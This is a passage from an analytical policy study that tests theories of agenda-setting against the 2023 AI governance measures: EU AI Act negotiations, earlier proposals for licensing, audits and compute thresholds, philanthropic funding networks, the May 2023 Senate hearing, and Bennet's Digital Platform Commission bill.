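| United States | Biden signed Executive Order 14110 | 334 | The Defense Production Act |
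| European Union | Negotiators agreed on the AI Act | 373 | A draft law from 2021 |

Italy acted fastest because its regulator needed no new law. China could add to rules it had written shortly before, and Biden could rely on an old statute. Differences in legal tools explain this order, which differences in alarm would not easily produce. The order therefore supports both the idea of friction and Kingdon's view that governments act with what is already available.

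However, the ranking depends on what we count. Blocking one product is a much smaller task than writing a law for a whole industry. The EU's figure also measures the time to a political agreement, and the duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, 976 days after ChatGPT's release. Every other EU country had the same data protection law as Italy, but none of them blocked ChatGPT. Existing powers can therefore explain why a government was able to act quickly, but not why it wanted to.

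The EU is the most informative of the four because the record of its negotiations shows what changed and when. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, traces the debate over general-purpose AI to 2021, whereas in the popular account ChatGPT surprised the negotiators and forced them to start again. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use, so a system for screening job applicants faced stricter rules than a spam filter. That left a gap for models with thousands of possible uses, which the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out in a consultation that August. In November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, raised the possibility of treating such models separately, and France took the idea further in 2022. By late 2022 the member states had agreed that providers of general-purpose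 systems should have some duties.

The European Parliament then added tiered rules for foundation models in June 2023, and the December agreement combined the two positions. In Uuk's view, ChatGPT made an already familiar problem "politically impossible to ignore". This is close to the combined account, because a proposal was already moving through the institutions when a burst of attention gave it urgency and strengthened it.

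Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, helped to shape these provisions, and has an obvious interest in showing that the Institute saw the problem first. But the main steps are on the public record, and their order is hard to dispute. It is still an open question how much of the final law existed before ChatGPT. The idea of putting duties on providers did, but the Parliament's tiers came seven months after ChatGPT's release.

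## Tracing the proposals and organisations that existed before the attention

If Kingdon is right, specialists had prepared most of what governments adopted in 2023 before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Checking this requires dates and a view of what counts as "prepared". An official under pressure can do much more with a draft bill or a test that an agency already runs than with an article saying that somebody should regulate algorithms. Earlier statements of an idea may turn up, so the dates below are the latest at which each idea can have begun.

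### Licensing

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt 2017) proposed requiring companies to get a federal agency's approval before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms, much as drug makers must from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that the company had taken adequate steps against misuse. Tutt had products such as self-driving cars in mind, and built on a 2014 paper in which the law professor Ryan Calo called for a Federal Robotics Commission. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, lists Tutt's article first in its survey of proposals for an "FDA for AI".

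Legal scholars also developed a milder scheme, under which companies could sell uncertified AI but would be strictly liable for any harm it caused, while people harmed by certified AI would have to prove negligence.

These proposals were precursors to the licences that Sam Altman suggested to the Senate in May 2023, but they were not the same. Tutt wanted approval before sale, for products with a known purpose. A licence for frontier models has to cover systems with thousands of possible uses, and may have to apply before training starts. One detailed plan to license advanced AI reached Congress in April 2023, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. The plan was ready before the May hearing,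 but it cannot be counted among the proposals that existed before ChatGPT's release.

### Red-teaming and outside audits

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, started from the problem that outsiders could not check AI companies' claims about their own systems. The 59 contributors came from OpenAI, Google, universities and several think tanks, and the work grew out of a workshop in April 2019. One of their ten recommendations was that developers should run red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers and look for flaws. They also wanted outside auditors to see confidential material and report whether a company's claims were true.

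Most of this advice was for companies. On auditing, Brundage and colleagues asked only for a task force to study how to do it and who would pay, because nobody had yet settled on methods. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), which several of the same people worked on, made the case for auditing again 20 months later, an example of softening up much as Kingdon described it.

Red-teaming was more developed than auditing. A growing number of companies already had red teams in 2020, so asking for test results was easier for a government than setting up a new licensing agency.

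### A government that measures AI for itself

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what harm they cause. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had contributed to the 2020 report while at OpenAI. They could point to a working example from 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some groups of people than for others.

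Whittlestone and Clark predicted that governments without this capacity would be taken by surprise and resort to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They made this prediction two years before the events of 2023, and it is close to how cascade theory expects officials to act in a scare.

Their paper is a clear forerunner of a government testing body, but a poor match for the reporting duty in Biden's order. In a footnote, they ruled out privileged access to company information and said that governments should study what an ordinary customer could buy, though they allowed that companies might privately share information about emerging security threats. The order instead required companies to disclose information that no customer could find out.

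### Computation as a measure and as a legal trigger

Brundage and colleagues wanted at least one AI company to measure in detail how much computing power a single project used. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments estimate such figures from published papers. Neither proposal tied a legal duty to the figures.

American export controls attached legal consequences to computing power before 2023. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above certain technical limits. It also restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined partly by a capacity of at least 100 petaflops, or 10¹⁷ high-precision operations a second. The threshold for computing clusters in Biden's order is a thousand times higher, at 10²⁰ operations a second, but the two are not strictly comparable because AI training uses less precise arithmetic.

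A month before the controls, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, received $50,532 for a workshop on compute, to bring together specialists in chip design, the infrastructure behind large models, and governance. The figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Grant 1glPLQ94nA*, a copy of the funder's record that the site marks as unverifiable.

By November 2022, American officials had already set legal thresholds based on numbers of operations, and specialists were discussing computation as a tool for governing AI. But neither the 2020 report nor the 2021 paper proposed a duty that begins when a training run passes a set number of operations, and the export controls applied to hardware, not to models.

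### What civil-rights and standards work contributed

Many of the earlier proposals had nothing to do with frontier models. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced in 2019, would have made large companies assess their automated decision systems for bias and other harms. The sponsors introduced a new version in February 2022 that would also have required companies to send summaries of their assessments to the Federal Trade Commission. Neither bill passed. Still, the second is a better forerunner of Biden's reporting duty than anything in the work on advanced AI described above, because it was legal text that would have required companies to report to a federal agency. It covered decisions about matters such as housing and jobs, and its requirements did not depend on how much computation a system used.

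The White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It was not binding, but it called for testing before deployment, continued monitoring and independent evaluation. NIST was writing its AI Risk Management Framework because Congress had ordered one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The agency circulated drafts in March and August 2022 and published the final version in January 2023, so the work was nearly done when ChatGPT was released.

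These projects came from people worried about discrimination, privacy and product quality. If the 2023 measures included testing and reporting, that does not show that people worried about extinction put them there.

### The inventory

Governments had also coordinated internationally on AI by then. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI in May 2019. The G20, which includes China, endorsed similar ones the next month. Governments were therefore familiar with voluntary declarations on AI well before the Bletchley summit.

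| Instrument | Early clear statement | State in November 2022 | New between then and May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Tutt, 2017 | Academic designs, for products with known uses | Alstott's plan; Altman's suggestion to the Senate |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Some companies did it voluntarily | Final NIST framework |
| Reporting by developers | Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2022 version | A bill that had not passed, aimed at automated decisions | The pause letter's call to track capable systems |
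| Compute thresholds | US export controls, October 2022 | Law for chips and supercomputers | The pause letter's limit, set at GPT-4 without a number |
| Government testing body | Whittlestone and Clark, 2021 | A detailed plan, and NIST's tests of face recognition | A British taskforce on foundation models |
| International coordination | OECD principles, 2019 | Voluntary principles | Group of Seven talks on generative AI |

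Every instrument in the table has a forerunner, so Kingdon's account passes its hoop test. Licensing had the longest history of the four instruments aimed at companies, but governments did not adopt it. Biden instead adopted a reporting duty combined with a compute threshold. The two parts came from different places, and no earlier proposal in the table had combined them. Kingdon allowed for such combinations, but if these parts were first combined in 2023, the work done that year mattered more than it would have if governments had simply taken up existing proposals.

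### What officials had in writing

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government had published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and ways of framing AI they contained. The journal accepted the article on 8 December 2022, so Schiff wrote it without knowing what would happen in 2023.

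Almost every document mentioned both innovation (59) and ethics (57), but innovation was the dominant frame in 40 and ethics in only 12. Cooperation, research and adoption, access to data, and worker training together made up 53 percent of mentions of solutions. Ethics often appeared in the introduction but took up less space in the discussion of what agencies should do.

Schiff's 16 categories of solution include testbeds, risk assessment, standards, and monitoring and reporting, but not licensing. Officials had therefore already seen these four ideas in their own documents, which may help to explain why the ideas later seemed acceptable. Licensing may still have come up occasionally, since the categories were broad.

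Officials before 2021 also cited different events from those of 2023. Of the 274 references to focusing events, nearly 96 percent concerned subjects like technical advances, business adoption and foreign competition rather than scandals or protests. Warnings from famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. One person did all the labelling. The documents also come mostly from the executive branch, so the pattern in Congress may have been different.

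Two official documents from 2021 came closer to the concerns of 2023. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, published its final report in March. The report was mainly about competing with China, but it urged NIST to provide standards and tools for testing AI and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Britain's National AI Strategy, published that September, said the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with broad human-level abilities that does not do what people want. Rishi Sunak made speeches about this risk two years later.

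### Who paid for the specialists

Much of the money for work on advanced AI came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through a foundation called Good Ventures.

Its largest project was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019) announced the launch in February 2019. Open Philanthropy explained why it funded CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). It expected that "demands for government action will become more frequent" as AI improved, and wanted policymakers to have good advice then. It also worried that CSET might attract attention too early and bring about premature regulation. Open Philanthropy was preparing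 for a policy window and apparently had no wish to open one.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | $400,352 | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2020 | CNAS | $116,744 | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
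| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 | Good Ventures |
| July 2022 | CNAS | $5,149,398 | Good Ventures |
| November 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5,160,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5,500,000 | Politico |
| May 2023 | RAND, for biosecurity | $10,000,000 | Politico |
| May 2023 | GovAI | $1,500,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10,500,000 | Open Philanthropy |

The grants listed up to November 2022 come to about $113 million, and CSET received nine-tenths of that. CSET says that by 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. It studied security and technology in general, so only part of this work concerned rules for AI companies. Besides Open Philanthropy, its backers included the Hewlett Foundation, which gave $2 million in 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity.

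CNAS, a defence think tank in Washington, used its grants for work on technological risk and military AI. One grant, of $101,187 according to Open Philanthropy, paid for a working group with experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank focused on extreme risks, urged the government in 2021 to follow progress in AI research more closely. Whittlestone later led its work on AI policy, and the Centre had contacts in government before the summit.

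RAND, which later helped draft Biden's order, was not an organisation that Open Philanthropy had built up beforehand. It is decades older than the debate, and the three grants to it in the table were made after ChatGPT's release. But its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been the first director of CSET, a member of the National Security Commission and a White House official. People who moved between institutions, as he did, may have carried ideas between them better than reports did.

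### The Horizon fellowships and their critics

In 2021 Open Philanthropy advertised a fellowship that would fund people with expertise in AI or biotechnology to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Applications closed that September, and the first congressional fellows were due to start in February 2022. Their duties could include drafting legislation. The programme soon passed to a new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group. Tax filings show much larger sums later, including $11.8 million from the Good Ventures Foundation in 2023, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

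Politico published its criticism in October 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed his order. It found more than a dozen fellows working on AI in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the May hearing and now backed licensing, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

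The critics complained mainly about conflicts of interest and priorities. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and the head of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders had an interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought attention to distant catastrophes would push aside concerns about bias and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that the network's influence was "all kind of hidden".

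Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, select people for their beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. He said that such schemes existed because government lacked technical staff, and that other organisations ran them too. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive and argued that rules on frontier models would burden rich companies most. RAND and CSET said that funders did not control their conclusions, and CNAS said that it took no institutional positions. Spokespeople for Blumenthal and Martin Heinrich, one of Schumer's three allies, said the senators made their own decisions.

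A document from August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it required no particular worldview. Openly selecting for an interest affects who applies, even if it is not a test of belief. However, members of the network disagreed about licensing. Clark of Anthropic publicly opposed it in June 2023, while Matheny and others supported it.

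Politico showed convincingly who paid the fellows and where they worked. It had much less evidence that a fellow had changed a bill, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. For scale, Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, noted that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, on all subjects together. The date is the most useful fact for Kingdon's account, because some of the people who could explain an AI proposal to a senator were due in their posts nine months before ChatGPT was released.

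### Planning for a surge of alarm

In spring 2023, some advocates working on AI governance were discussing "risk awareness moments", after which concern about extreme risks would be high enough to make extreme measures possible. They considered whether to cause or hasten such a moment, and whether doing so would do more harm than good. One reason for caution was that many of the measures they favoured would be hard to put in place quickly. They also borrowed the idea of social cascades from Sunstein.

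This is good evidence that some advocates understood their position much as Kingdon and Sunstein would have described it. It is weaker evidence that they planned in advance, because the discussion took place after GPT-4 and the pause letter, when concern was already rising. Open Philanthropy's 2019 expectation is better evidence of advance planning.

### Ready proposals that went nowhere

Anyone who starts from the measures of 2023 and looks backwards will find forerunners, and will be tempted to think that preparation made them succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialists had 300 proposals ready in 2022 and governments adopted six, while another 50 proposals appeared in 2023 and governments adopted one. Six of the seven successes would then be old, which looks like strong support for Kingdon. But the success rate would be 2 percent in both groups, so preparation would have made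 no difference. A fair test has to include the failures, and there were plenty:

- Congress created neither Calo's robotics commission nor Tutt's agency.
- The Algorithmic Accountability Act failed twice. Gibson Dunn's *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems Annual Legal Review* (2020) described several high-profile AI bills from 2019 whose effects companies had yet to feel.
- Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to rank AI systems publicly, for instance by fairness or energy use. The measures of 2023 included no such ranking.
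- An early bill, which *America's First AI Legislation* describes, would have set up a federal advisory committee on AI. It did not pass, though the 2020 Act later created a similar committee.

The last case shows how hard it is to say that a proposal has failed, because a bill can fail to pass while its main idea reappears in another bill.

It is also debatable how ready these proposals were. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, questioned whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically and institutionally feasible. Government monitoring of AI remains unfinished. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to require reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

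Predictions from the time are a useful check on hindsight. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, an attack on the idea of a new AI regulator, came from writers who a year earlier had predicted an onslaught of rules on algorithmic fairness. That was a sensible guess in 2022, when the White House had been working on the Blueprint, the Algorithmic Accountability Act was back before Congress, and far more text had been drafted on fairness than on frontier models.

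## Testing the accounts on the May 2023 Senate hearings

The Senate subcommittee's session of 16 May 2023 is mainly useful for testing the theories' claims about how proposals come to be taken seriously. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript covers nearly three hours, in which 13 senators questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. It is a good record of what people proposed, but not of what they privately thought. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, and Cory Booker both mentioned earlier private conversations with Altman, and those conversations may have mattered more than anything he told them in public.

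### A cloned voice and a memory of social media

Blumenthal opened with a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. This opening would have served an availability entrepreneur very well, because it gave everyone in the room an example to remember.

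Other senators had also tried ChatGPT. Amy Klobuchar's staff asked it for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and the tweet sent voters to a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn had it write a song in the style of Garth Brooks. This counts against the informational part of a cascade, because these senators had seen the faults for themselves.

Extinction hardly came up. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Josh Hawley's list of harms was lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. Marcus and Altman both remarked that the hearing had spent little time on longer-term risks.

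The senators also did not defer to the most alarmed campaigners. Booker said that nobody was going to pause, and Blumenthal compared a pause to "sticking our head in the sand". Even Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". If a cascade had made it risky for senators' reputations to express doubt, we would expect them to have been more cautious about dismissing a pause.

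The senators worried more about their own record on social media. At least seven of the 13 compared AI with social media, usually to say that Congress had acted too late. Richard Durbin regretted Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Altman objected that chatbots are different because people use them alone and their output spreads through other services.

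Kingdon would call the senators' regret feedback from an existing policy, and Baumgartner and Jones would call it a backlog. Kuran and Sunstein could answer that senators feared looking complacent a second time. All three readings fit what the senators said, but the regret was about harms that Congress had been discussing for years, so a scare that began with ChatGPT cannot explain it.

### Ten proposals and where they came from

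Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman wanted an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. One of the tests would check whether a model could copy itself and escape.

Jon Ossoff then asked how a law should define what it covered. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest but would have to change as algorithms improved, and that he would prefer one based on capabilities. Asked which capabilities, he offered to follow up later. When Ossoff pressed him, he named the ability to manipulate people and to help create new biological agents. OpenAI had therefore asked for licences without a ready definition of which models would need one.

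Marcus proposed a safety review like the FDA's for drugs, a monitoring agency with power to recall products, and more money for safety research. He also wanted a cabinet-level organisation and an international body. He had turned from technical writing to policy only in February, after Microsoft kept its chatbot Sydney on the market despite the bot's disturbing behaviour. He said repeatedly that he was no expert on agencies.

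Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with impact assessments for the riskiest ones. When Lindsey Graham asked whether AI needed its own agency, she answered, "I don't think so", but she conceded that some tools might need a licence. She later told Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

| Proposal | Main advocates in the room | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models | Altman, Graham, Peter Welch | An old idea, with nuclear power as the senators' model |
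| Compute threshold | Altman | An answer to Ossoff, though export controls already used one for hardware |
| Safety review before release | Marcus | Drug regulation; Tutt had developed the comparison in 2017 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Altman | OpenAI's own practice |
| Independent audits | Altman | Earlier work, including the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues |
| Rules for particular uses | Montgomery | IBM's position for several years, close to the EU's 2021 draft |
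| Scorecards and "nutrition labels" | Blumenthal | Food labels and the government's tests of face recognition |
| International body | Marcus, Altman | Nuclear inspection and the physics laboratory CERN |
| Commission for digital platforms | Welch | A bill from 2022 |
| Right to sue AI companies | Hawley | Ordinary liability law; Hawley mentioned no draft |

Hardly any of these ideas was new, but the details were improvised, such as who would need a licence and what an applicant would have to prove. That is a problem for Kingdon's account, because he expected successful proposals to be workable as well as familiar. Senators could easily grasp the idea of licensing, but the proposal to license frontier models was still little more than an analogy with licensing in other fields.

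### Who wanted an agency

Graham, a Republican, supported licensing most clearly. He argued that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Welch, a Democrat, concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology, and he also endorsed licences. Durbin hoped for "a great U.S. agency". Booker pointed out that several agencies regulate cars, and encouraged Welch to work out the right design for AI. Mazie Hirono agreed that much more powerful systems would need a licensing scheme but could not picture one for the tools of 2023.

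The two senators who ran the subcommittee were less enthusiastic about a new agency. Hawley said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and he preferred to let people sue the companies. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" a new agency without enough money and scientists, and thought regulation had produced five failures for every success. Their doubts came from long experience with other agencies and had little to do with AI.

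### The hearing that fewer people watched

On the same day, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on the government's use of AI. Sawlani noted that most people were watching Altman. Senator Alex Padilla went back and forth between the two rooms.

The second hearing dealt largely with harms that had already happened. Peters (2023), in *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, described an algorithm that wrongly steered tax audits towards Black taxpayers, and others that at least a dozen states had used to decide who got disability benefits. Thousands of people lost help they needed to live independently. According to Gibson Dunn, Richard Eppink, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, testified that people there could not challenge such decisions because they had no access to the system that made them. Rand Paul,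 the committee's senior Republican, worried more that officials would use AI for surveillance and censorship.

The committee had also advanced a law on government AI in 2020, and the White House budget office was still preparing the guidance that the law required. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho testified that 88 percent of agencies had not submitted required plans on AI, and that a report on staffing due in July 2022 had not appeared. Ho (2023) recommended appointing chief AI officers, an idea borrowed from an earlier law that created similar posts for data and evaluation.

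Afterwards the committee approved a bill to train federal managers in AI, which Peters had introduced the week before to extend an earlier law on training for procurement staff. The less publicised hearing had a bill that could advance, at least as far as the full Senate. A training programme is much easier to pass than a licensing agency, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of publicity. It fits Kingdon's view that cheap, familiar and fully drafted proposals do best, and it provides a real example of a backlog for Baumgartner and Jones's account.

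### An old bill with new definitions

Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act is the best example in the hearings of an old solution being attached to a new problem. Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, introduced the bill on 12 May 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. It would have created a federal commission to regulate online platforms. His office's announcement, *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022), justified the bill with concerns about teenagers' mental health, disinformation and unfair competition, and cited the FDA, the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as models.

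Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had already published a blueprint for such an agency in 2019, and it welcomed Bennet's bill as in line with its recommendations. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022).

Bennet and Welch introduced a new version of the Digital Platform Commission Act on 18 May 2023, two days after the Altman hearing. Two summaries from Bennet's office, the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (2022) and the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023), show how much they changed the bill.

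| Part of the bill | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | Harms of digital platforms | Adds that AI may magnify those harms |
| Algorithms covered | Those that decide how to present information to users | Adds those that make decisions or generate content |
| Possible rules for the largest platforms | Fair and transparent algorithms | Adds audits, accountability and explainability |
| Children | No specific code | A design code and standards for checking age |
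| Commission | Five members | Five members |
| Expert council | 18 members | 18 members |
| Budget | $100 million, rising to $500 million | $100 million, rising to $500 million |

The new version of Bennet's bill proposed the same institution but described a broader problem. The 2022 version already covered algorithms "derived from AI", so Bennet did not have to add AI to an unrelated bill. But the new version was only loosely suited to frontier models. It still regulated platforms that connect consumers with each other or with sellers, and its summary did not mention licences or model training. A developer that sold a dangerous model directly to businesses might have fallen outside it.

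The hearing did not prompt the revision. Bennet told Axios (2023) on 2 May that his office was already preparing to reintroduce the bill and seeking support from colleagues. He also said that "freaking out" was not the right response to AI. The hearing still helped him. On the day of the reintroduction, Axios (2023) reported that the idea of an agency had gained momentum after Altman endorsed one.

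Bennet continued to make this connection in a Senate speech on 21 June, which his office publicised as *On Senate Floor, Bennet Makes the Case for a New Federal Body* (2023). He argued for the commission as a way to regulate both platforms and AI. In a letter to majority leader Chuck Schumer that September, Bennet (2023) presented a new agency as the right response to the moment. This matches Kingdon's description of coupling by a policy entrepreneur almost exactly, and the evidence is unusually direct because the same senator wrote both versions.

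### From doubts in May to a framework in September

Although Blumenthal and Hawley had questioned whether agencies work, the framework for an AI law that they released in September 2023 began with licensing by an independent oversight body. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, listed four other parts: legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

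The framework looks like a bargain, combining the licences that Altman and Graham had supported, the liability that Hawley had preferred, and the transparency that Blumenthal had requested in his opening remarks. Herweg and colleagues would expect political entrepreneurs to package proposals this way when trying to build a majority. Hawley and Blumenthal also came from different parties, whereas Bennet and Welch were both Democrats.

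CSET describes its own contributions modestly and does not claim to have supplied the plan. It pointed to its work since 2020 on recording AI incidents, which it thought could help a regulator define the harms that licences should prevent. Its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new organisation to license AI software. CSET also hoped its work would "continue to inform" such proposals.

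There is no evidence here that any passage in the framework came from CSET. The June testimony came after Altman's, and a database of incidents is useful for many kinds of regulation. An adviser in Blumenthal's office, where one of the fellows described earlier was working, might have brought in ideas from the think tanks, but that is only a possibility. The link between Bennet's 2022 and 2023 bills is far stronger.

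According to news reports at the time, a bill based on the framework was expected. Congress did not enact the framework or create a licensing agency.

### How each theory explains the missing law

Kingdon's account fits this result fairly well once it includes the second stage that later scholars added. The hearing placed licensing on the agenda, and Blumenthal and Hawley began making it acceptable to others, but they did not win over a majority. A sceptic may reasonably object that "the decision window never opened" only restates that no law passed. The theory adds something only if we can use it to identify what was missing. The two candidates here are a precise definition of which models would need a licence and agreement on whether to create an agency at all.

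Friction explains why proposals failed without enough agreement. Durbin told the hearing that the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down". AI also fell under more than one committee. The Judiciary Committee had heard Altman, but the Senate sent Bennet's bill to the Commerce Committee, and Congress Docket's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) records no action after that. Blackburn had said at the hearing that these two committees would have to decide together how to proceed on privacy. A proposal could therefore win support from senators at a hearing without reaching the people who had to approve it.

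The spread of AI across committees also gives some support to punctuated equilibrium's account of venues. Chris Coons promised hearings on AI and intellectual property, and Klobuchar took up election misinformation in the Rules Committee, which she chaired, so each addressed a part of AI related to existing work. But AI did not move from one closed group of policymakers to another, because the subcommittee that questioned Altman already handled technology and had held a hearing on Section 230 in March.

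The cascade theory fits the evidence least well. Superfund passed about two years after the publicity over Love Canal, so Congress's failure to act in 2023 did not immediately refute the theory. But the longer Congress went without passing a licensing law, the harder it became to argue that public alarm had left legislators with no choice. A weaker version of the theory is still plausible, in which alarm led to the hearings but the Senate's rules then impeded legislation.

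### Did companies want licences to protect themselves?

Durbin could not remember another time when large companies had come to the Senate and pleaded for regulation. A common suspicion is that they hoped to keep out competitors. Marcus raised it at the hearing, warning that a regulator might burden small companies so heavily that only big ones could comply. Hawley worried that companies would take over the regulator.

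Suppose, for illustration, that meeting the conditions of a licence costs $10 million. That adds 2 percent to the cost of a model for a company spending $500 million on it, but 50 percent for a rival spending $20 million. A leading company might be willing to pay the extra 2 percent.

Altman had raised a similar concern just before Marcus spoke, and Marcus said he agreed. Altman wanted regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and wanted new rules to leave room for start-ups, open-source developers and independent researchers. In the example, if only models costing more than $100 million needed a licence, the small rival would pay nothing. Once it built a model expensive enough to need one, the licence would add at most 10 percent to the cost. Such a threshold addresses much of the complaint about small developers, but it would not stop a regulator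 from delaying or refusing licences for companies trying to catch up.

Altman also said that very few companies would be able to afford frontier models, and that this had some benefits because regulators would have fewer companies to watch. If he was right, OpenAI had less need of a licensing scheme to limit the number of competitors, though a critic could call his argument convenient for OpenAI.

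The companies disagreed. IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules on uses of AI, so the claim that "the industry" asked for licences is wrong. Marcus vouched for Altman's sincerity, but Altman could sincerely support a rule that would also help his company.

Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. He had already warned in 2023 that regulation might slow the United States and let China get ahead, so the later testimony doesn't prove that his original request was never serious. And if OpenAI had wanted licences mainly as protection, it would have had a reason to keep pressing for them. It is at least as plausible that asking for regulation earned goodwill and carried little risk, since any law was a long way off. OpenAI's private comments on draft bills would be better evidence than his testimony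 at either hearing.

### Verdicts on the predictions

The evidence from the hearings favours Kingdon's account of where proposals came from, but friction better explains why they went no further. Congress adopted none of the main proposals, so the conclusion about their origins has to rest on the proposals that senators and witnesses discussed.

| Observation | Evidence from this case | Verdict |
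|---|---|---|
| Age of the proposals | Most had earlier versions or came from other fields, but the details of licensing were improvised | Favours multiple streams, moderately |
| Who carried them into government | Bennet and Welch had invested in a commission a year earlier; Altman and Marcus were newer advocates | Favours multiple streams, strongly for the commission and weakly for licences |
| Whether content follows vivid harms | Cloned voices and elections got much of the attention, while the proposed agencies would have covered far more | Mixed; a cascade fits the talk better than the proposals |
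| Venue and image | Several committees claimed a share of AI, but senators mostly applied an image they already had of social media | Some support for punctuated equilibrium on venue, little on image |
| Official activity before 2023 | Congress had a platform bill in 2022 and had passed laws on government AI since 2020 | Counts against a sudden start, and so against a cascade |
| What remained once attention fell | The commission bill stalled and the framework produced no statute, but Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024), including Graham and Elizabeth Warren, still wanted an agency that January | Favours multiple streams and friction; these senators did not retreat as a cascade would predict |

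## Testing the accounts on the October 2023 US executive order

The Senate hearings led to many proposals but no law. Executive Order 14110 took effect, so we can compare its text with earlier proposals to see what the drafters kept, weakened or left out. It is harder to learn how they made those choices, because most accounts of the drafting come from White House aides who were promoting the order, and one comes from a senator who wanted to discredit it.

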